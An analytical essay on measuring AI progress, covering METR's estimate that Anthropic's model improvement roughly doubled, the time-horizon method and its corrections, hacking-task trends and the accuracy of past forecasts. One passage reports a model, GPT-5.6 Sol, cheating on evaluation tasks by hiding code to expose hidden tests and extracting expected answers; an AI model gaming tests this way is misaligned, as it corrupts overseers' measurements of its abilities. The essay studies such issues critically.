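METR published its own assessment on November 5. The assessment relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

"Twice as fast" has a clear meaning here only if a point on the index represents about the same amount of progress at every level. If points were easier to gain near the top, the index would rise faster even if the underlying work continued at the same pace.

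The estimate also depends on the date chosen for the break. There is only about a year of data after October 2025, so moving the break by a few months changes which models determine the later slope. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, shows that the index in Anthropic's earlier figures had sped up by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the break date. An analyst who chooses the date after looking at the graph will tend to find a larger acceleration, because the point where the curve bends most is the easiest to notice.

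METR then chose to include models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones (Models 2, 3 and 4), which finished training between July and October, and an older one from 2022. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos had caused a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

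Additional data points can add little information. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster, and tries several ways of selecting the data to guard against this. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models. The two score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. dprkay takes them to be variants of the public models. If so, they add little independent evidence, and the argument for a steeper slope depends more heavily on the final Model 3 and Model 4.

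dprkay's own preferred account is a large jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. The distinction matters for predictions, because a jump happens once. If part of the past year's gain came from one, next year's gain should be smaller unless there is another jump or the slope steepens again.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices. The confidence interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after the analyst has picked a method.

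When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was and the 1.9 estimate too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors would make the 1.4 estimate less reliable.

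Besides the index, METR used about 15 interviews, staff surveys and data on computing, headcount and the efficiency of training methods. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreed. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a judgement based on everything METR saw, and it covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that these are tasks that software or a language model can grade automatically. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

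### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR called the figure uncertain but was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so it doesn't mean that AI made Anthropic 80% faster. If $s$ is AI's share of the increase, then

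$$a = \frac{g}{1 + (1-s)(g-1)}$$

If $g$ is 1.9, the pace has risen by 0.9 of its old level. Other causes account for a fifth of that increase, or 0.18, so without AI the pace would be 1.18 times the old one. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an $a$ of about 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, assuming each time that AI accounts for 80% of the increase.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before ($g$) | Pace compared with no AI ($a$) |
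|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's main index estimate | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| METR's overall judgement | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Under these assumptions, $g$ would have to be about 2.7 for AI alone to double the pace. The true $a$ is probably somewhat higher than the value in the table, because the calculation leaves out some help that AI was already giving Anthropic's researchers before October 2025.

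METR's claim that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI hasn't doubled its pace. Which ratio applies depends on how one reads Anthropic's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, said after reading the assessment and the policy that it "looks like" Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's interviews and surveys are also consistent with AI having doubled the pace, although METR found the staff's reports hard to interpret.

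In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The slope of Epoch's index for the whole industry roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. nostalgebraist points out that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's slope showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the same improvement in training, arriving a year later, shouldn't explain Anthropic's.

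METR's finding about compute doesn't settle this, since a better training method can raise scores faster without total compute growing faster. The timing also favours nostalgebraist to some extent. The slope changed in October 2025, and four months later Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that when Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic credited the jump in capability to human work. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its claim about AI's share is about the pace in October 2026, by which time Claude was doing much more.

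If Anthropic simply adopted a better training method, its progress should continue at the new rate without speeding up further. If AI is driving the change, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, unless something else holds it back. METR's summary mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which is mild evidence for AI's role. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident about this either.

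### What Anthropic removed

The public version of METR's report is missing most of the evidence that could settle the question. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing parts.

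ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy.

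METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it, so the missing pages can't be assumed to contain proof. The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which removes one reason to doubt that judgement, but it could still misread ambiguous data.

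### Revision or progress

Published figures for Anthropic's acceleration rose from "at least 1.5" in September to 1.9 in November. Much of that rise could reflect real progress or a change in what the number measures, rather than early estimates that were too low. The first figure is a minimum and the last is a central estimate. The 1.7 from the Haiku card lies well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates don't clearly disagree. Models 3 and 4 finished training after July, so anything they contributed to the 1.9 isn't evidence that Anthropic mismeasured the models it had in July.

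METR's review of the August report offers a better case for a revision because it concerns the same models at the same date. Anthropic publicly said that its speed-up was below two, while METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. But METR got its estimate of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. If the public claim was too low, that was mostly because Anthropic left out how close its private estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was, which better measurement would not have fixed.

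Researchers outside the company also seem to have underestimated the change. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's central estimate is well above that, although METR considers a speed-up as low as 1.3x plausible.

METR says in its summary that its own figure may be too low if it has given too little weight to the most recent growth, to further automation of research, or to signs that the index sometimes rises more slowly than real-world impact. The figure may be too high if METR has underestimated causes other than AI, if progress has been faster on tasks that are easy to check than on other tasks, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, since a return to a normal pace would then look like an acceleration.

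Outsiders can test part of this with METR's published graph by fitting the later slope only to models that Anthropic had finished by mid-July. If that slope is already close to twice the old one, Anthropic's August statement understated the pace at the time. If it is much lower, most of the difference came from later models. The result would be rough because the graph has so few models, and it would not show how much of the change AI had caused.

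## Extrapolating capability trends

METR detected the change in Anthropic's pace by fitting lines to models' past scores. Forecasters extend lines like these to estimate when a model will first be able to do something. Many use METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work and so have no built-in maximum, unlike test scores, which can't exceed 100%.

### How METR derives a time horizon

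*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which requires knowing how long each task takes a person. METR paid skilled programmers to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as 2 hours long. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and excluding the failed attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 of about 170 tasks, researchers estimated the time themselves.

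Each model then attempts every task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the decline:

$$p(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the time a human needs for the task, $p$ is the chance of success and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as $L$ grows. At $L = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h \times 0.25^{1/\beta}$, or a quarter of $h$ if $\beta$ is 1. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

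A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The hours measure how much human work a task takes, and models usually finish much faster than people. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) corrects the misreading that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours.

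The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240), or about seven months. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's horizon together.

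METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better. METR doesn't fit a curve that eventually levels off, because the data show no slowdown and small differences in the early points would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

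### Extending the line

If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The table shows the horizon that each of four doubling times implies for March 2026, thirteen months later.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 3.6 hours |
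| 143 days | Models from 2024, in the original paper | 6.8 hours |
| 4 months | Later estimates of the trend since late 2024 | 9.5 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, on METR's January 2026 tasks | 22 hours |

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A forecaster who used either doubling time from the original paper in spring 2025 would have predicted a horizon below that interval. The 4-month and 89-day doubling times give forecasts inside it, and the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

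The Mythos result is weaker evidence for the 89-day doubling time than it seems. METR published that estimate in January 2026, using models up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. About nine of the thirteen months it appears to predict had already passed. A fairer test starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and forecasts four months ahead. A 7-month doubling time then gives 7.9 hours, a 4-month one 10.7 hours and an 89-day one about 14 hours. These forecasts are within a factor of two of each other, and Opus 4.5's own horizon could have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes, so we can't tell from the Mythos result which doubling time was right.

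The choice of doubling time matters much more over longer periods. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes 7.4 doublings, which would last until mid-2029 at seven months each but until December 2026 at 89 days each. Their central estimate was mid-2029. They noted that the faster recent trend could bring the date forward to 2027 or late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

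### Corrections in both directions

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The horizons of the older models fell and those of the newer ones rose.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
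| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These are revisions, because the models hadn't changed. The revisions shortened the doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the thirteen-month forecast in the example from about 12 hours to 22. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had kept the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

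The next correction went the other way for the newest models. METR's software had included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, so a strong model's curve fell to 50% at too long a task length, which overstated its horizon. METR (2026) explained in March that removing the penalty had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had little effect on forecast dates because, at a doubling time of four months, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about 40 days.

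The same note tried other reasonable ways of analysing Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the fix | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

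Oddly, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon gets shorter when its results on short tasks improve. The model occasionally fails a task that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. This moves the 50% point toward longer tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Without the trivial failures, the 50% horizon drops by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

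Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Among the tasks with the longest recorded times, overestimates probably outnumber underestimates, so a model that solves them gets credit for too many hours. METR stresses that the size of this effect is very uncertain, but most of the alternatives to its standard method that it tried lowered recent 50% horizons, and many raised the 80% ones. The standard method therefore probably overestimates the strongest models' 50% horizons and underestimates their 80% horizons.

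### Why estimates fail near the ceiling

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. The new set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. People had completed and timed 5 of the 31. METR called the set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, within weeks of releasing the tasks. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

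The estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is therefore not a firm minimum, since its interval starts at 8.5 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the top of the interval depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

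A few tasks can also make progress appear to accelerate. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. However, METR found that leaving out the 15% of tasks with public solutions reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally moved by 5% to 10%. If GPT-5.2's stayed near six hours, Opus 4.6's lead shrinks from 100% to about 20%. At that pace, a doubling would take nearly eight months instead of two. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem found in several of them.

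Cheating on tests makes capability trends harder to extrapolate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

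At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

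METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to judge one model when the measurement has failed, but it assumes that the trend continues. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the first model to depart from the trend, METR would have been slow to notice by reasoning this way.

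METR had also used the trend to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, when the measurements were better. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, called that on-trend and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. But the confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which covers about nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time, so a model several months ahead of the trend could have passed the same check.

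### The doubling time for hacking tasks

AISI applied the same approach to hacking, with an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both its November 2025 trend, which doubled every 8 months, and its February 2026 trend, which doubled every 4.7 months. Six months of growth from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would give about 27 minutes at the November rate and 39 minutes at the February rate, but AISI estimates about 2 hours for the best models.

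The February trend doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect a problem that affects every model, such as errors in the task lengths. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

Other researchers found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The research firm Lyptus tested hacking skills with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's doubling time also gets shorter with a later starting point, from 196 days since 2019 to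 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024, so any quoted doubling time depends on the period chosen.

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, less than METR's longest, and only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. But a model with a true success rate of 61% on tasks of this kind would still solve six out of six about one time in twenty. To show by this reasoning alone that a model succeeds at least 80% of the time, AISI would need it to solve 14 out of 14 such tasks.

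AISI keeps the token cap partly because models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. The resulting trend shows only how fast models improve under the cap.

### Why a changed slope is hard to recognise early

A new doubling time shows up only as new models arrive, and each one is a noisy measurement. Suppose that $n$ models come out at even intervals over $T$ months, and that their horizons scatter around the trend by $\sigma$ doublings. The standard error of the slope, in doublings per month, is roughly

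$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose models typically scatter around the trend by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. With one model a month for six months, the standard error of the slope is about 0.14 doublings per month. If the doubling time has shortened from seven months to four, the slope has risen from 0.14 to 0.25, and this change of 0.11 is smaller than the standard error. After a year, the standard error is about 0.05 and the change is a little over twice as large. An analyst could begin to tell the two rates apart only at that point, when the horizon would already be more than twice what the old trend implied.

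Because of that delay, forecasts are too low when progress speeds up and too high when it slows down. Kwa and colleagues saw an early sign of a faster trend in 2025, when o3's result was well above the long-run trend line. A gap that large would have been very unlikely by chance (p = 0.006), but it came from one model, and they wrote only that the trend may have accelerated. METR dates the change inside Anthropic to October 2025, but the measured slope became public more than a year later.

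As with Anthropic's index, the high scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's hacking tasks could be a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the measurements fit both. If the scores reflect a one-off jump to a 2-hour horizon and growth returns to doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon will be about 12 hours a year later. If the rise from 16 minutes to 2 hours marks a new trend of doubling about every two months, it will be about 128 hours.

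The trend line can also bend even if models keep improving at the same rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and estimated from the data how hard each task length is for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

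Part of the fast growth since 2024 came from this easy stretch. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes eighteen months later. More than two and a half of those six doublings were below 30 minutes. Comparing only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 gives a rough check that avoids the easy stretch. Their horizons went from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, which implies a doubling every 113 days. That is slower than METR's figure of 89 days but nearly twice as fast as the trend since 2019. So the easy stretch may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all.

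### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR raised the ceiling on its time horizon measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

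The update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so it doesn't show what developers' unreleased models can do. For the longer tasks, researchers again have to estimate most human completion times, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. The judgement tasks are even harder to extrapolate, because researchers can't calculate a doubling time from a score of zero, and a run of zeros doesn't show how soon the first success will come.

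Critics, including Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, have long argued that METR's trend rests on contrived tasks and on human times from a small, biased sample. In Kwa and colleagues' own data, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to solve a set of METR's internal software problems, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Using the maintainers' times instead would make a model's horizon on such work 5 to 18 times shorter. That would make a forecast date 9 to 17 months later at a four-month doubling time, but it wouldn't change the trend's slope if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks.

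Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the slope as well. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI, and argues that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than forecasters predict by extending METR's trend. At OpenAI, he says, the 80% horizon for real work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. His argument seriously challenges the use of the trend to forecast automated research. But four months is too short to establish a slope, for the same reasons that make an acceleration hard to confirm. The tasks may also have changed, since staff who trust a model more will probably give it harder work.

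Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress was slower on messy tasks. They scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on these and the less messy ones. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so this is weak evidence about work that only a person can judge. A forecaster has more reason to extend the trend to hacking, where results are mostly easy to check, than to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

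## How dated forecasts turned out

Many people adjust trend lines for things they think the lines leave out. When they write down a quantity and a date, anyone can later check how accurate they were.

### Forecasts tied to danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore about five years too late or more.

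Part of that miss may have had little to do with AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* compared models with virologists after collecting the forecasts, according to its abstract, so respondents had to guess both how well a model would do and how well a team of experts would. Anyone who overestimated the virologists would have predicted too late a date, an easy mistake given how low individual virologists scored on the test.

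The same experts gave a median 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median rose to 1.5% if a model had matched the virologists by early 2026. Models have since met that condition, but nobody can tell whether the 1.5% estimate was accurate. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely on the first estimate and 98.5% likely on the second, so it would hardly favour either. Even if the 1.5% estimate applied to every year, it would take about 200 years in a row without one to show that the estimate was too high at the usual 95% level.

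Even knowing the annual risk wouldn't show how much the models had added to it, because that depends on what the risk would have been if they had failed the test. The respondents may also have treated an early pass as a sign that AI was progressing quickly in general. If so, some of the rise to 1.5% reflects other abilities they expected models to have by 2028. The survey's estimate of how much safeguards would help has a similar weakness, because nobody will observe 2028 both with and without them. Experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers had to screen orders for genetic material.

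The fivefold rise to 1.5% did not appear in a later panel's median forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that began after August 2025. The panel's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists and the new definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The two panels may have had different members, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent.

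The same panel overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial. The virologists were furthest off. Their median forecasts were that 30% of novices with the internet alone and 40% of those with AI would succeed, but the results were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

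In the same field, one forecast predicted that AI would reach a test score years later than it did, and another predicted a rate of laboratory success with AI that was about five times too high. Someone who concluded from the first error that biologists underrate AI, and raised the laboratory forecast to compensate, would have made that forecast less accurate.

Forecasts about hacking and company risk levels had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about the end of that year. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 62%, but the best model scored 82%. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they were partly predicting what companies would report.

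The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. OpenAI also raised its levels for cybersecurity and model autonomy from low to medium, changes to which respondents had given 60% and 65% chances. If the three changes were independent, the chance of all three under these forecasts would be about 12%, which is too high to show a bias. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast on weapons to forecasters underestimating how much models could help non-experts. But the question was about OpenAI's classification, which a company can raise as a precaution. Respondents may have been right about how much models help novices, since Active Site's trial found no clear overall benefit for them, but wrong about what OpenAI would do.

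### Forecasts of general capability

Forecasts made further ahead did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

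Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so neither group consistently underestimated new technology.

The same organisation now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the panel's forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did better, and that his own forecasts were also too slow. The table combines his figures with the panel's published figures.

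| Measure | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 (median expert) | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters, according to Todd) | 5.7% |
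| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, according to Todd) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd is right about the direction of every miss, but some of the misses look different when checked against the original surveys. He says that most people expected a time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, and dates METR's result of 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 May. That result passed only the public's median, though with more than seven months left in the year, later results were likely to pass the others too. The panel saw a starting figure of 1.5 hours in April. Doubling every seven months, as horizons had since 2019,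 would bring that to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6.

The two later figures for LiveCodeBench Pro don't match. Todd says AI reached 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. Both are far above the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026. However, a reader noted in a comment under the post that the hard set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast therefore amounts to about two problems, GPT-5.2's score to five, and Todd's figure to eight if he used the same set. GPT-5.2 passed the experts' 2030 forecast within weeks by solving those five problems.

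The forecast for work hours is the least convincing miss. According to Murphy and colleagues, the panel was told that AI assisted about 2% of US work hours in November 2024. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. People who forecast 4% expected use to double in about a year. If the share rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by around 40%, so their forecast was too low because their starting figure was too low, even though they overestimated growth.

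The largest miss in Todd's comparison depends on an unconfirmed proof. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, notes that formal validation may take years. If the proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

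Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was much closer, though by March she thought it was too low. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people over eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

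That new forecast was well beyond what METR's tests could measure reliably. It assumes that horizons double roughly every 89 days. Doubling every four months would give about 50 hours, or nearly 50 if Opus 4.6's true starting point was the 7 hours it managed on METR's private tasks. Either result would make the January median too low. The median would be high enough only if the lower starting point was right and growth had also slowed back to a doubling every seven months.

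### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Leaders of AI companies have tended to predict advances too early. Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. He calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, which is fair for predictions about the next product. But forecasts that can take up to three times as long to come true are much less useful at longer range, where five years could mean fifteen. The leaders' most important claim, which Murphy and colleagues summarise as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, is mostly not due yet.

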